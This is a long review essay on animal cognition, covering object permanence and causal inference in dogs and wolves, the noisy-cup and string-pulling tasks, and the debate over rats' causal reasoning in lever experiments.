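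The rotating beam and Piaget's test are both called invisible displacement, and this has confused the dispute. On the beam, the treat stays in the container where the dog saw it disappear, but in Piaget's test it is moved out without the dog seeing, and the dog has to work that out from the empty container. Zentall and Pattison's review, *Now You See It, Now You Don’t* (2016), concludes that dogs can understand an invisible displacement, which it defines as a trial in which the container holding the object moves. Collier-Baker's conclusion and Fiset and LeBlanc's were about the unseen transfer, so the two sides disagree less than their wording suggests.

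Dogs' difficulty with invisible displacements doesn't seem to come from living with people. Some researchers had suspected that domestication weakened dogs' grasp of objects, since a dog can rely on its owner. But Fiset and Plourde (2013), in *Object permanence in domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) and gray wolves*, found that both dogs and wolves passed tests of visible displacement and failed tests of invisible displacement. Wolves have to find prey that disappears, so hunting does not by itself make an animal good at Piaget's hardest test.

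### Evidence from surprise

In violation-of-expectation tests, dogs don't have to search for the object. Zentall and Pattison describe one in which an experimenter put an object behind a screen, and the screen then appeared to swing back through the space the object occupied. Dogs looked longer at this than at a screen that the object stopped. They also looked longer when an object seemed to have changed colour or size behind a screen. In a study by Bräuer and Call, dogs sniffed more when one kind of food went into a container and another kind came out. These results suggest that dogs remember something about what a hidden object is like, as well as where it went.

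Völter and colleagues point out that the looking-time studies used live demonstrations, so experimenters could have unintentionally cued the dogs. They add that people scored the dogs' looking by hand from video, which could have introduced errors. The team's first two experiments in 2023 used on-screen animations and an automatic eye tracker. Each dog rested its chin on a support while the experimenter stayed out of the room.

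In the first experiment, where the ball vanished behind a narrow pole, each dog had already seen the ball roll behind a wide wall three times and not come out. On the associative explanation, the dogs had only learned from these showings that the ball disappears at that point, so its disappearance behind the pole should not have surprised them. It did surprise them, which suggests that they took account of the obstacle's width.

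In the second experiment, 17 dogs watched a ball roll behind one wall, cross a gap, roll behind a second wall and come out on the far side. In the impossible version, the ball went behind the first wall and came out from behind the second without crossing the gap. The dogs' pupils widened more in the impossible version, and the dogs looked at the gap when the ball should have been there. They also looked longer at the ball at the end, but only on the first showing. The ball vanished and reappeared at the same times in both versions, so the dogs were not simply responding to how long the ball was away or where it ended up.

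The third experiment used real balls on a small stage and 63 dogs, each of which saw only one version. A hidden rod moved the ball, and in the impossible version a second, identical ball sat behind the second wall. The owners wore blindfolds. The dogs that saw the impossible version again looked longer. Then the experimenter put out a copy of the ball with two other toys and let the dogs do what they liked for three minutes. Dogs that had seen the impossible version spent an average of 44 seconds with the ball, compared with 16 seconds for the others.

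The evidence for a difference in play is weaker than the evidence for a difference in looking. The difference in play was statistically significant when time with the ball was measured as a share of the three minutes (p = 0.040), but not quite when it was measured as a share of the time spent with all the toys (p = 0.057), and individual dogs varied a great deal. The dogs were also no more likely to go to the ball first. Human infants responded more specifically in a comparable study by Stahl and Feigenson. The 11-month-olds who saw an object apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who saw it hang in the air tended to drop it, as if to find out what was odd about it. Völter and colleagues do not claim that their dogs were testing a hypothesis, and surprise may simply have left the dogs more interested in the ball.

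Association can still explain the results of all three experiments if the dogs had learned at home that small obstacles hide things briefly and large ones hide them for longer. This explanation must be quite elaborate to predict that a dog will glance at a gap between two walls at the right moment, but the data don't exclude it. The dogs were all adult pets with plenty of such experience, whereas researchers can rule out prior experience in newly hatched chicks.

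### Why looking and searching can disagree

In children, the two methods give different answers. Spelke and colleagues found that four-month-old infants looked longer when a ball appeared to roll through a solid barrier. But when other researchers rolled a ball towards a barrier behind a screen, two-year-olds did not search for it in the right place. Rhesus monkeys also show knowledge of solid objects in one kind of test but fail to use it in the other.

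In a search, the animal has to predict where the object is, remember that prediction while other things move, choose between several places and resist going to the most conspicuous one. In a looking test, the animal sees the outcome and only has to register that something is wrong. A weak or vague expectation could be enough to cause surprise but not to guide a search. A dog might be surprised to see an empty space where the toy should be, even if it could not have picked the right box out of four beforehand.

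In some respects, a correct search is no better evidence than a surprised look. Dogs can search correctly because of a person's position, a smell or a habit, and researchers have to rule these out one at a time. Once they have, success after a delay shows that the dog has stored a place and can use it, though it may not have stored much. Fiset and LeBlanc describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shifted the boxes, the walls and the experimenter after a toy had disappeared. The dogs still ran mainly in the direction in which they had seen it vanish, and relied on their surroundings only when that direction was no use. We learn more about what dogs remember from the colour and size experiments, but a dog that notices a change of colour might be comparing what it saw before and after the screen hid the object, without representing the object while it was hidden.

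Together, the two kinds of evidence strongly support one form of object permanence in dogs. Dogs that see an object go out of sight remember where it went, find it more than nine times in ten when nothing else has moved, and expect to see it again once nothing hides it. Researchers still dispute whether dogs can infer that an object has left its container out of sight. Dogs in those tests usually did better than chance but relied heavily on the container's position, and no study using the later controls has shown them reconstructing the move. The surprise experiments described above don't help here, because none staged such a transfer. A dog would have to see the empty container come out from behind a box, and then see the box lifted to reveal either the toy or nothing. The beam experiments test an ability between these two, and they give good evidence that some dogs update an object's place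 when its container moves.

### Where an object is and what moves it

None of this amounts to causal reasoning. A dog that remembers a toy is behind the third box can fetch it. But that memory doesn't help the dog predict what an action would do to the toy, such as whether tilting the floor would make it roll or whether blocking the gap between two boxes would stop it there.

Piaget's invisible test comes closer, because someone could solve it by reasoning back from the empty container to the event that emptied it. They could also solve it by exclusion, which needs no notion of cause: the toy was in the container or behind the box, and it isn't in the container. Both methods lead to the same box, but some researchers have tried to detect exclusion in dogs from the speed of their searches.

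Experiments on solid objects are more promising because they involve one object stopping another. Espinosa, Tecwyn and Buchsbaum (2022), in *Searching high and low*, had 64 dogs search for food above or below a shelf, and success depended on what the test let the dogs see. The swinging screen and the collision study by Völter and Huber also concern what one object does to another. A dog that searches on top of a shelf may be using the causal fact that shelves stop falling food, or it may only remember last seeing the food near the top. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to arrange the shelf so that each would lead the dog to a different spot.

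## Do dogs infer causes? Cups, strings, tubes and collisions, 2001 to 2026

Since 2001 researchers have tested dogs in situations where inference and habit should lead to different behaviour. Some experiments test only inference by exclusion. Others test whether a dog can reason from an effect back to its cause, or predict what a string, a tube or a shelf will do.

### The third screen

In 2001 Watson and colleagues adapted Piaget's invisible displacement test to measure search speed. An experimenter put a toy in a container, carried it behind three screens in turn and came back with the container empty, having secretly pocketed the toy. Watson's team reasoned that a searcher who infers should speed up on the way to the third screen after finding nothing behind the other two, because it is the only place left. A searcher who has only learned to associate screens with toys should slow down,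 because each empty screen weakens the association. Children aged four to six sped up, and dogs slowed down.

The two predictions move in opposite directions after each empty screen. If the toy is equally likely to be behind any of the three screens, the chance that it is behind the next one rises from a third at the start to a half after one empty screen and 1 after two. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an empty screen is a trial without the outcome, so λ is zero and the link loses a fixed fraction of its strength. With αβ = 0.3, a link that starts at 1 falls to 0.7 after one empty screen and 0.49 after two.

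Tsiourti (2023), in *Food vs. Toy*, a master's thesis from the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna, noted that Watson's speed measure included the time a dog spent exploring each screen as well as travelling. A dog that was sure the toy was behind the last screen might search longer there, and so look slow because it was confident. Tsiourti timed exploring and travelling separately in 43 dogs, and then in another 45 after changing the warm-up trials. Some dogs searched for food and others for a favourite toy.

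The dogs slowed down in both experiments. They took about 17% longer to cover the same distance with each additional screen, according to Tsiourti's statistical models. The time they spent exploring did not change reliably, and it made no difference whether they were looking for food or a toy.

This is good evidence that dogs slow down, but weaker evidence that they don't infer. The toy really was gone, and a dog might allow for that possibility. Suppose the dog thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the person kept the toy and a 1/6 chance that it is behind each of the three screens. After two empty screens, the chance that the toy is behind the third has risen from 1/6 to 1/4, but the chance of finding it behind any screen has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4. A dog whose speed depended on its overall chance of finding the toy would slow down even if it reasoned perfectly. Nearly half of the dogs also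 took an indirect route, for example by going back to a screen they had already checked or visiting their owner on the way.

### Dogs that seem to exclude

Dogs do better in some simpler tests. In *Dog-logic*, Erdőhegyi, Topál and colleagues (2007) hid a ball under one of two upturned flowerpots while a barrier blocked the dog's view. Each pot was two pots, one inside the other. The experimenter could lift the inner and outer pots together to show what was underneath, or only the outer one, which moved the pot but showed nothing.

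In one condition she lifted the empty pot, showed the dog that there was nothing under it, and left the other pot alone. The 35 dogs usually went to the empty pot, choosing the one with the ball on only 26% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. In another condition she again showed the empty space under one pot, but also lifted the outer part of the other. The dogs now chose correctly on 73% of trials. In a second experiment, with 30 dogs, the pots were lifted by nylon strings from the next room, so that the person's hands and gaze played no part in the demonstration. The dogs chose correctly on 28% and 67% of trials, respectively.

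Each dog had only two trials of each kind, so it had little chance to learn the answer during the test. Erdőhegyi and colleagues concluded that dogs can infer by exclusion, but that a strong attraction to whatever moves, or whatever a person handles, often hides the ability. Tsiourti points out that an animal can learn to avoid a place it has seen is empty without expecting anything at the other place. This is a simpler explanation for the good scores, since a dog choosing between two pots only has to avoid the empty one.

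The best-known case of exclusion in a dog is Rico, a border collie that Kaminski, Call and Fischer tested in 2004. Rico could fetch about 200 objects by name. The researchers put an unfamiliar object among familiar ones in another room. The owner asked for a familiar object first, then for something by a name Rico had never heard, and Rico usually brought the unfamiliar object. Because the familiar request came first, he wasn't just picking up whatever was new. Rico may have reasoned that the new word couldn't refer to any of the objects whose names he knew, or he may have learned from years of training that unfamiliar words go with unfamiliar things.

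In 2008, Aust and colleagues tried to rule out a preference for novelty in a touchscreen experiment with six dogs. The dogs first learned that touching some photographs brought food and touching others did not. They then saw a photograph that never brought food next to a new one, and three of the six preferred the new one. Those three could have been excluding the unrewarded photograph or could just have liked new things, so the researchers paired the photographs they had chosen with even newer ones. The three dogs kept to their earlier choices. This is quite good evidence of exclusion, though an animal that has touched a picture several times may go on touching it out of habit.

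### The cup that rattles

None of these tests requires any knowledge of causes, but the noisy cup test is meant to. An experimenter hides food in one of two opaque cups and shakes both. Only the cup with food rattles.

If the experimenter shakes only the full cup, the animal hears a rattle and can reason from effect to cause that something is inside. Logicians call the pattern "if there is food, the cup rattles; it rattles; so there is food" affirming the consequent. It is a fallacy, since a stone would rattle too, but it is a reasonable bet when food is the usual cause. An animal could choose the full cup without this reasoning, because it has learned to link rattling with food or because a moving, noisy cup attracts its attention.

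If the experimenter shakes only the empty cup, the animal hears nothing. To choose correctly, it has to reason that food would have made a noise, so the shaken cup is empty and the food must be in the other one. Inferring that the shaken cup is empty is a valid argument called denying the consequent. A learned link between rattling and food doesn't help, because neither cup rattles. Silence is evidence only if the cup has been shaken, since a still cup is silent whatever it holds. An animal that avoids the shaken cup and chooses the still one therefore seems to take account of the effect the shaking should have had.

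In 2004 Josep Call gave this test to chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. As a group, they chose the cup with food whether he shook the full cup or only the empty one. Control tests suggested that the apes were not just attracted to noise and did not avoid silent shaken cups in general. Call concluded that they understood that the food caused the noise. However, later studies found that orangutans preferred the rattling cup only weakly or not at all.

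Bräuer and colleagues compared dogs with apes in a 2006 paper subtitled "social dog, causal ape". When the experimenter shook the empty cup, the dogs chose the full one on less than 40% of trials. Like Erdőhegyi's dogs, they were drawn to the cup that had moved. The dogs were better than the apes at following a person's pointing and gaze.

### Wolves and the retest of 2025

Lampe, Bräuer and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves*, tested whether domestication was responsible. They studied 12 wolves and 14 dogs living in packs under the same conditions at a research centre in Austria, along with 12 pet dogs. For the causal cues, the experimenter hid under a table and either shook a full and an empty container or set out two shapes, one of which tilted because there was food beneath it. Only the wolves chose correctly more often than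 chance. The two groups of dogs did about equally badly, so living in a human home seemed to make little difference. Lampe and colleagues suggested that wolves need to solve problems for themselves, and that natural selection had relaxed in dogs because people look after them. They also said that wolves might have learned more about objects by exploring them more persistently.

The experimenter in that study always shook the full cup first and the empty one second. A wolf that went to whichever cup moved first would have been right every time. Rivas-Blanco, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Inference in wolves and dogs*, therefore repeated the test at the same centre with ten wolves and eleven dogs. They varied the order when they shook both cups, and added three conditions: shaking only the full cup, shaking only the empty cup, and shaking neither. A curtain hid the experimenter. Before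 the test, they set out what an animal would choose under each of five strategies:

| Strategy | Both cups shaken | Only the full cup shaken | Only the empty cup shaken | Neither shaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the cause of the noise | Full cup | Full cup | Full cup, or random | Random, or one favourite side |
| Goes to the most conspicuous cup | Full cup | Full cup | Empty cup | Random, or one favourite side |
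| Goes to the last cup shaken | Last cup shaken | Full cup | Empty cup | Random, or one favourite side |
| Goes to the first cup shaken | First cup shaken | Full cup | Empty cup | Random, or one favourite side |
| Understands nothing | Random, or one favourite side | Random, or one favourite side | Random, or one favourite side | Random, or one favourite side |

The top row includes "or random" because few species have shown that they can reason from a missing noise. An animal might understand what a rattle means and still infer nothing from silence. Shaking only the full cup is the least informative test, because four of the five strategies lead to the same choice. Lampe's version, in which both cups were shaken and the full one always came first, could not distinguish understanding from choosing the cup shaken first or the most conspicuous one.

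Each animal had 16 trials in each condition, and these were the average rates of correct choice:

| Condition | Wolves | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cups shaken | 58% | 53% |
| Only the full cup shaken | 64% | 73% |
| Only the empty cup shaken | 47% | 27% |

The dogs' 27% shows that they mostly went to a cup because it had moved, even though it was silent. The wolves' scores are harder to interpret. Taken alone, they would fit the top row of the first table: slightly above chance when both cups moved, better when only the full cup did, and random when only the empty cup did. But the order of shaking mattered, which is evidence against understanding, because an animal that knew what the rattle meant would have no reason to favour the last cup shaken. When the experimenter shook both cups, the wolves chose the last one shaken 66% of the time and the dogs 60%. Assuming that the two orders were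 equally common, wolves chose the full cup on about 74% of trials when it was shaken last and only 43% when it was shaken first. The corresponding figures for dogs are 64% and 43%.

These results largely remove this task as evidence that wolves have a causal advantage over dogs, but they don't prove that either species lacks the ability. The animals never saw inside the cups and nobody showed them that food rattles in one, although they all knew the sound of kibble against plastic. They also had little incentive to think harder, because always choosing the most conspicuous cup was rewarded on half the trials. Rivas-Blanco and colleagues say the design may have distracted the animals. In an earlier experiment on capuchin monkeys, only one of eight solved a shaking task at first, but three did after they had handled the containers. Researchers working with African grey parrots gave extra training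 to birds that failed. Differences between species can therefore partly reflect how much experience or training the animals received.

When both pots moved, Erdőhegyi's dogs usually chose correctly after seeing an empty space. But when both cups moved and one rattled, the dogs in Austria did little better than chance. Dogs seem able to act on an absence they can see, but not on one they would have to infer from a missing effect, such as the lack of a rattle.

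Chimpanzees have recently passed a much harder test of this kind. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published in *Science* in 2025, Schleihauf, Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one box, then conflicting evidence that it was in another. The evidence could be strong, such as seeing the food through a window, or weak, such as hearing something rattle. The chimpanzees switched boxes when the second piece of evidence was stronger and kept their original choice when it was weaker. An animal that always followed the latest cue would have switched both times. In a further experiment the researchers undermined the earlier evidence, for example by revealing that a stone had made the noise, and the chimpanzees took this into account. Nobody has reported a comparable result in dogs.

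### Strings and boards

In a string-pulling test, the dog can see the connection between cause and effect. In 2005 Osthaus and colleagues put a treat on one end of a string, behind a barrier where dogs could see it but not reach it, and left a wooden block on the other end within reach. Dogs learned to pull the block when the string ran straight towards them. When the string lay at an angle, they tended to paw at the spot nearest the treat, where there was nothing to pull. When two strings crossed, they tended to pull the wrong one. The researchers concluded that dogs can learn to pull strings for food without understanding that the food moves because it is connected to the string.

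The crossed strings are the most informative arrangement because the block nearest the treat belongs to the unattached string, so a dog that goes for the nearest end and a dog that follows the connection make opposite choices. Riemer, Müller and colleagues, in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) can learn to attend to connectivity*, used arrangements in which distance from the treat was no longer a clue, and a few dogs learned to follow the connection and choose the right string. But a dog could learn to attend to a visible join between string and food without knowing that pulling one end moves the other.

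Dogs have a similar record with boards. In the support problem, an animal can pull either of two boards towards itself, one with a reward on it and the other with a reward beside it. In 2011 Range and colleagues found that dogs could choose the right board. Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *Dogs learn to solve the support problem based on perceptual cues*, attributed this success to learning what the correct arrangement looks like.

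Inexperience with objects might explain these failures, since pet dogs don't often handle strings and boards. Müller's group tested this idea in *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience* (2016), comparing ordinary pets with dogs that had been given much more practice with objects on four physical problems. The extra practice didn't appear to affect how well the dogs solved the problems, but inhibitory control did. Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back an impulse, such as running straight at food. Some failures may therefore come from impulsiveness, and a dog that lunges at the nearest string may know more about strings than we can tell from its choice.

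### Tubes, walls and shelves

In the diagonal tube task, an experimenter drops a treat into the top of a slanting, opaque tube, and the treat comes out in a box to one side. Young children tend to search directly below the point where the object went in, which psychologists call a gravity bias. Tecwyn and Buchsbaum (2019), in *What Factors Really Influence Domestic Dogs’ (Canis familiaris) Search*, gave 112 dogs seven versions of the task to test whether dogs share this bias.

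Dogs don't understand how a tube determines where a treat lands. In Tecwyn and Buchsbaum's experiments, dogs found a treat dropped into a transparent tube, where they could watch it move. They failed when the tube was opaque, even if they could hear the treat rolling through it, and most often searched the middle box first. When the researchers removed the features that seemed to be misleading the dogs, performance improved but was still no better than chance. The tube and the box it led to were in full view throughout, so a dog only had to know that a thing dropped into a tube stays in the tube.

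The evidence on solid barriers is more mixed. In 2010 Kundey and colleagues rolled a treat down a sloping tube into a box, which sometimes had a wall across the middle. From the first trial, dogs searched the near side when the wall was there and the far side when it was not. But the treat may have made a different noise when it hit the wall, so the dogs could have heard where it stopped. In 2014 Müller and colleagues designed a test without that problem, and all 28 of their dogs failed it over 50 trials. Their apparatus was more complicated, however, and the dogs had to learn to pull a lever before the test began. Espinosa and colleagues think this may have made the problem harder, because a dog would have to work out what its own pull would do as well as what the wall would do.

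Espinosa and colleagues therefore went back to a simple shelf, in four studies with 16 dogs each. The experimenter dropped a treat through the top of an open-fronted cabinet, and flaps of cardboard or vinyl hid where it landed. The dog could push aside an upper or a lower flap. A fan covered the sound of the landing, padding softened it, and extra treats hidden in the padding masked the smell. The studies differed in how much the dogs could see:

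| What the dogs saw | Where the treat was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf ends visible, and the treat falling towards the shelf | Always above | 14 of 16 dogs right on the first trial |
| Shelf ends visible, fall hidden | Always above | 11 of 16 right on the first trial, 15 of 16 better than chance over 12 trials |
| Interior visible at the sides with no shelf in it, fall hidden | Always below | Better than chance overall, with learning |
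| Interior hidden, shelf sometimes present and sometimes absent | Varied between trials | At chance, with no learning |

The dogs in the top two rows could have succeeded by searching nearest to the point where the treat disappeared. The study in the third row tests this because it had no shelf. Dogs following that rule would still have searched above, but they searched below, as they would if they had noticed that the shelf was missing. This is the best evidence that dogs take some account of solid barriers when they search.

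But within each of those three studies the correct place never changed. A dog could learn in a few trials that the food was always above, or always below, and ignore the shelf. Only the last study required the dogs to change their choice between trials, and they failed. They also had the least to look at in that study, so they may have failed because of the missing view or because of the switching. In a test comparable to the second study, two-year-old children searched the wrong place or chose at random. The dogs did better overall than those children and about as well as children of two and a half. Great apes also needed a few trials before they were reliably right.

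Dogs know more about barriers when they are the ones that have to get through. In *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception*, Starić, Arnauer and colleagues (2026) let pet dogs walk to food through either of two openings in a fence, which were covered with different materials (a plastic plant, paper or wood). The researchers report that the dogs showed some understanding of which materials they could get through. In everyday life a dog pushes against doors, bushes and curtains and finds out at once which give way, but it has much less practice at predicting where a falling treat will stop.

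### Collisions and failed attempts

In *Dogs' looking times and pupil dilation response reveal expectations about contact causality*, Völter and Huber tested for causal expectations without requiring the dogs to perform a task. They showed 14 pet dogs animated balls on a screen. In one version, a rolling ball hit a stationary one and stopped, and the second ball rolled away. In the other, the first ball stopped short of the second, which rolled away without being touched. The movements and timing were identical, so the versions differed only in the gap between the balls.

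The dogs' pupils were larger after the version with the gap, starting about a second after the second ball began to move. Once the balls had stopped, the dogs also looked longer at the first ball than they did after a real collision. After a real collision they looked longer at the second ball, which had moved last. Völter and Huber think the apparent launch from a distance may have made the first ball more interesting. Human infants react similarly from about six or seven months.

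The dogs evidently noticed something odd, but this doesn't tell us what they expected. They might have been surprised that the first ball stopped, or that the second one started, for no reason. A pet dog has seen many balls but would rarely have seen one start moving on its own, so a learned link between contact and movement would also produce the surprise. The experiment did not include a delay between contact and movement, which psychologists use with infants to check that timing matters as well as touch. The result shows that dogs are sensitive to a visible feature of collisions, and any knowledge of collisions requires that sensitivity.

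Dogs may reason about causes better when the causes are people, since they have lived with people for thousands of years. Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Do dogs rationally infer the cases of failed actions?*, tested this in two matching experiments in which dogs watched people succeed or fail at opening two gates. In one, the pattern of successes and failures pointed to a person who wasn't competent, as when a woman fails at a gate that other people open easily. In the other, it pointed to a gate that was hard to open, as when everybody fails at it. Bastos and colleagues expected that dogs might manage the experiment about people even if they failed the one about gates, but the dogs did not make the rational inference in either. The researchers had registered their plan before collecting data, so they are unlikely to have chosen the analysis to suit the result, though they leave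 open whether the method was at fault.

### The case for "Popperian" dogs

The Viennese researcher Ludwig Huber, who took part in several of these studies, reaches a much more favourable conclusion in *Popperian Dogs* (2026). The philosopher Karl Popper observed that a creature can try out an action in its head and reject a bad idea instead of dying from it. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, called such creatures Popperian. Huber argues that dogs are Popperian, citing findings on exclusion, selective imitation and taking the perspective of others.

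Huber's evidence for exclusion consists of Rico, the touchscreen dogs and a few other "gifted word learners" that learn the names of objects without deliberate training. He accepts that the touchscreen result holds for only a minority of dogs. In the imitation study, dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw, though dogs normally prefer to use their mouths. The watching dogs copied the paw method when the demonstrator's mouth was free, but used their own mouths when the demonstrator had a ball in its mouth. They behaved as if the ball explained why the demonstrator had used its paw. Huber notes that they could also have been responding to what they saw, without thinking about the demonstrator's reasons.

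In Huber's most relevant example, dogs first learned that a woman had forbidden them to take food from two plates. A gap in a curtain let them see her chopping carrots when they stood at one plate but not at the other. Later, while she was absent, a loudspeaker played the chopping sound. Of the 36 dogs that heard it, 28 went first to the plate where they had been unable to see her, compared with 20 of the 37 dogs that heard street noise. The dogs that heard chopping behaved as if the woman who caused the sound were there.

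This looks like reasoning from an effect to its unseen cause, which dogs failed to do with the cups. But these dogs had heard the chopping while they watched the woman chop, whereas nobody had shown the dogs in the cup test a piece of food rattling. That single pairing could have made the dogs associate the sound with the woman strongly enough to be wary. Huber himself gives another explanation, in which dogs avoid any place from which they last saw the person because they have learned that people react when a dog can see them.

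Other findings in the review are less clear. In one test with 260 dogs, a person pointed to an empty bucket. More dogs followed her advice when she had been out of the room while the food was moved, and so was honestly mistaken. But children and apes do the reverse in similar tests, and so did the terriers in the sample. Another version, with 240 dogs, depended on what the person could hear and found no significant difference.

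The argument's main weakness is that *Popperian Dogs* doesn't discuss the results with strings, tubes and shelves, or the failed attempts at the gates. In those experiments a dog has to predict what an action or a mechanism will do, which is the ability it would need to try out actions in its head. Exclusion is a different skill, and none of the evidence for it concerns the result of an action the dog has never tried. Huber's case is stronger for the social findings, though the failure in Bastos's experiment about people's competence counts against a general ability to reason about why people succeed or fail.

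### Visible patterns and hidden causes

In *Causal Cognition in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (2007), Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli proposed a distinction that helps to sort these results. They argued that animals are often very good at learning **perceptual regularities**, patterns in what they can see, hear or feel, such as which features of a tool go with success and which events follow which. They found no good evidence that animals also represent **unobservable causes**, such as a force, a weight or another animal's belief, as the reason for what they observe. They thought that neither traditional associationism nor human-style inference described animals well.

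The table lists the main tests of dogs, together with a rule that would produce the same behaviour without any hidden cause.

| Test | What the dogs did | Rule that predicts the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Three screens, two already empty | Slowed down | Expect less after each empty screen |
| Both pots moved, one shown empty | Chose the other on 67–73% of trials | Avoid a place seen to be empty |
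| Only the empty pot or cup moved | Chose correctly on 26–28% of trials | Go to what moved |
| String at an angle, or crossed strings | Pawed near the food or pulled the wrong string | Go to the nearest point |
| Opaque diagonal tube | No better than chance | Start in the middle |
| Shelf, same correct place throughout | Better than chance | Learn the place that pays |
| Shelf, correct place changing | At chance | None needed |
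| Ball sets off without contact | Surprise | Expect movement after contact |
| Attempts at gates | No rational inference | None needed |

Most of this evidence fits Penn and Povinelli's account. Dogs do well when they can see the useful information, as with the transparent tube, and badly when they have to infer something they can't perceive, such as the treat's route through an opaque tube. Dogs could also see whether the balls touched, so the collision result doesn't require them to infer a hidden cause. The silent cup fits best, because an animal can use the silence only if it represents the noise food would have made.

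The rules in the right-hand column are all different, and people devised most of them after seeing the results. A dog that started with the middle box in one test and pawed near the food in another was not following a single principle. Almost any success fits some perceptual rule, so Penn and Povinelli's distinction is useful only where following a rule and reasoning about a hidden cause would lead to different choices. Failures are ambiguous too, because impulsiveness, the pull of moving objects and unfamiliar apparatus can all hide an ability. Together, the results give no strong evidence that dogs have a causal model of any of these devices, and moderately good evidence that they don't usually rely on one when they search.

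The stone in the chimpanzee study suggests a sharper test. A cup with a stone in it sounds much like a cup with food in it, so an animal that has only learned to link rattling with food should expect food in both. An animal that represents food as the cause of the rattle should stop trusting the sound once it has seen the stone go in. It should also distrust the sound if it makes the noise itself by knocking the cup. Dogs have not had either test, and in the experiments described here they mostly watched people shake, drop and lift things. What an animal expects after producing an event itself is a separate question, tested most directly in rats.

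## Rats, levers and the difference between seeing and doing, 2006 to 2018

In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and his colleagues gave rats a lever that let them cause an event themselves, and measured what the rats then expected. This is the most direct test of causal reasoning in an animal so far, because the rat has to predict the result of an action it has never taken. It also avoids a problem with tests that use tubes, shelves and strings, which an animal may fail only because it doesn't know how the apparatus works. Blaisdell and Waldmann make this point about earlier tests of chimpanzees.

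In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) used the earlier example of the light, the tone and the food, with a lever in place of the button. Rats that can tell seeing from doing should expect food less after making the tone than after only hearing it.

### The first experiment

The procedure took nine days and began with 32 hungry rats (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006, *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*).

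1. On the first day, the rats learned that a feeder in the chamber wall sometimes offered sugar water for ten seconds.
2. On each of the next six days, they had four trials of each of three kinds, in mixed order. A ten-second light came before a ten-second tone, the same light came before sugar water, or a noise and sugar water came together.
3. On the last two days, a lever appeared for the first time. No light flashed and no food came.

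In the test, some of the rats produced ten seconds of the tone each time they pressed their lever. Each had a partner in the next chamber, called a yoked control, whose own lever did nothing. The partner heard the tone whenever the first rat pressed, so both heard it at the same moments, but only the first rat caused it. Other pairs did the same with the noise. On the second test day, each rat switched to the other sound and the other role.

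To measure how strongly a rat expected food, the researchers counted how often it poked its nose into the feeder during each sound. They included the noise because it had been paired directly with food, so they expected rats to treat it as a cause of food. A rat that produced the noise itself should still expect food, so it should not make fewer nose pokes.

They analysed data from 23 rats, after excluding five that had not learned to respond to the light and losing the data of four to equipment failure. Rats that produced the tone poked less during it than rats that only heard it (F(1,21) = 5.12, p < 0.05). Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in twenty. Producing the noise made no detectable difference to how much they poked (F < 1).

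The rats that only heard the tone poked about as much as those that only heard the noise, although the tone had never been paired with food. They had evidently connected the two through the light. This doesn't require a causal model, because psychologists have known since the 1930s that animals can link two events through a third.

If rats reason about causes, pressing the lever should make them expect food less after the tone but not after the noise. The evidence for causal reasoning depends on this difference, and the direct test of it was borderline (F(1,21) = 4.31, p = 0.05).

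### The causal chain

The lever might have had less effect on the rats' response to the noise only because the noise had a stronger link to food. In Experiment 2a, the researchers therefore compared two groups for which the tone was the same number of steps from food. The first group learned, as before, that the light came before the tone, while the second learned that the tone came before the light. Both then learned that the light came before food. For the second group, the tone starts a causal chain that leads through the light to food, so a rat that produces the tone by pressing the lever should still expect food.

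Because the light would fill the first 10 seconds after the tone ended, the chain rats should expect food between 10 and 20 seconds after it. In that period, they poked equally often whether they had produced the tone or only heard it. Rats with common-cause training, in which the light led to both tone and food, poked less if they had produced the tone (F(1,35) = 11.55, p < 0.01).

The result is weaker than it looks. Food had followed the light as immediately as the tone had, so the common-cause rats had most reason to expect food while the tone was on. During the tone, rats that produced it with the lever made fewer nose pokes overall than rats that merely heard it, but this reduction did not differ significantly between the common-cause and chain groups. The difference that favours a causal model appeared only after the tone, when the common-cause rats had little reason to expect food.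 In that later period, chain rats that merely heard the tone also poked less than common-cause rats that merely heard it, so pressing the lever had less room to reduce their poking. A further experiment did show that chain rats poked more than rats that had never had the tone and light paired, so they had learned the sequence.

### Actions, clicks and first presses

Blaisdell and Waldmann describe three follow-up experiments that they published in 2008 with Kenneth Leising and a fourth colleague. The first two tested whether any event just before the tone would have the same effect as a press. Some rats heard a new click immediately before each tone, at the times when other rats' presses produced the tone. The press reduced nose pokes but the click did not, even when it lasted as long as the press.

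In the third experiment, rats changed roles between two test days. Rats that had made the tone with the lever on the first day poked more on the second, when they only heard it, and rats tested in the opposite order poked less on the second day. The lever's effect lasted only while the rat was using it. A causal reasoner should behave this way. Someone who has just watered the garden does not conclude from the wet pavement that it rained, but may well do so the next morning if the hose has stayed off.

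The team also pooled the first test trial of every rat with common-cause training, and found the drop on the first tone that a rat produced. This matters because only the first press is strictly new to the rat. After several presses, it could have learned that pressing brings no food.

All three findings fit causal reasoning, but they would also follow if pressing a lever kept a rat away from the feeder for a few seconds. This distraction would begin with the first press and end when the rat stopped pressing, and a click wouldn't produce it because it doesn't keep a rat at the lever. Only the noise and the chain can separate the two explanations, because a rat busy with a lever should poke less whatever the sound means.

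### Busy at the lever

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed exactly this explanation, which psychologists call **response competition**. They repeated Experiments 1 and 2a at Cardiff University and recorded lever pressing as well as visits to the feeder. When rats had produced the sound, they went on working the lever during it and approached the feeder less. The Cardiff results also differed from the original ones on the two controls:

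| Sound that the rat produces | Causal model predicts | Response competition predicts | 2006 result | 2009 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, after common-cause training | Fewer pokes | Fewer pokes | Fewer | Slightly fewer in Experiment 1, not significant |
| Noise that came with food | No change | Fewer pokes | No change | Fewer |
| Tone at the start of a chain | No change | Fewer pokes | No change 10–20 seconds after the tone | Fewer |

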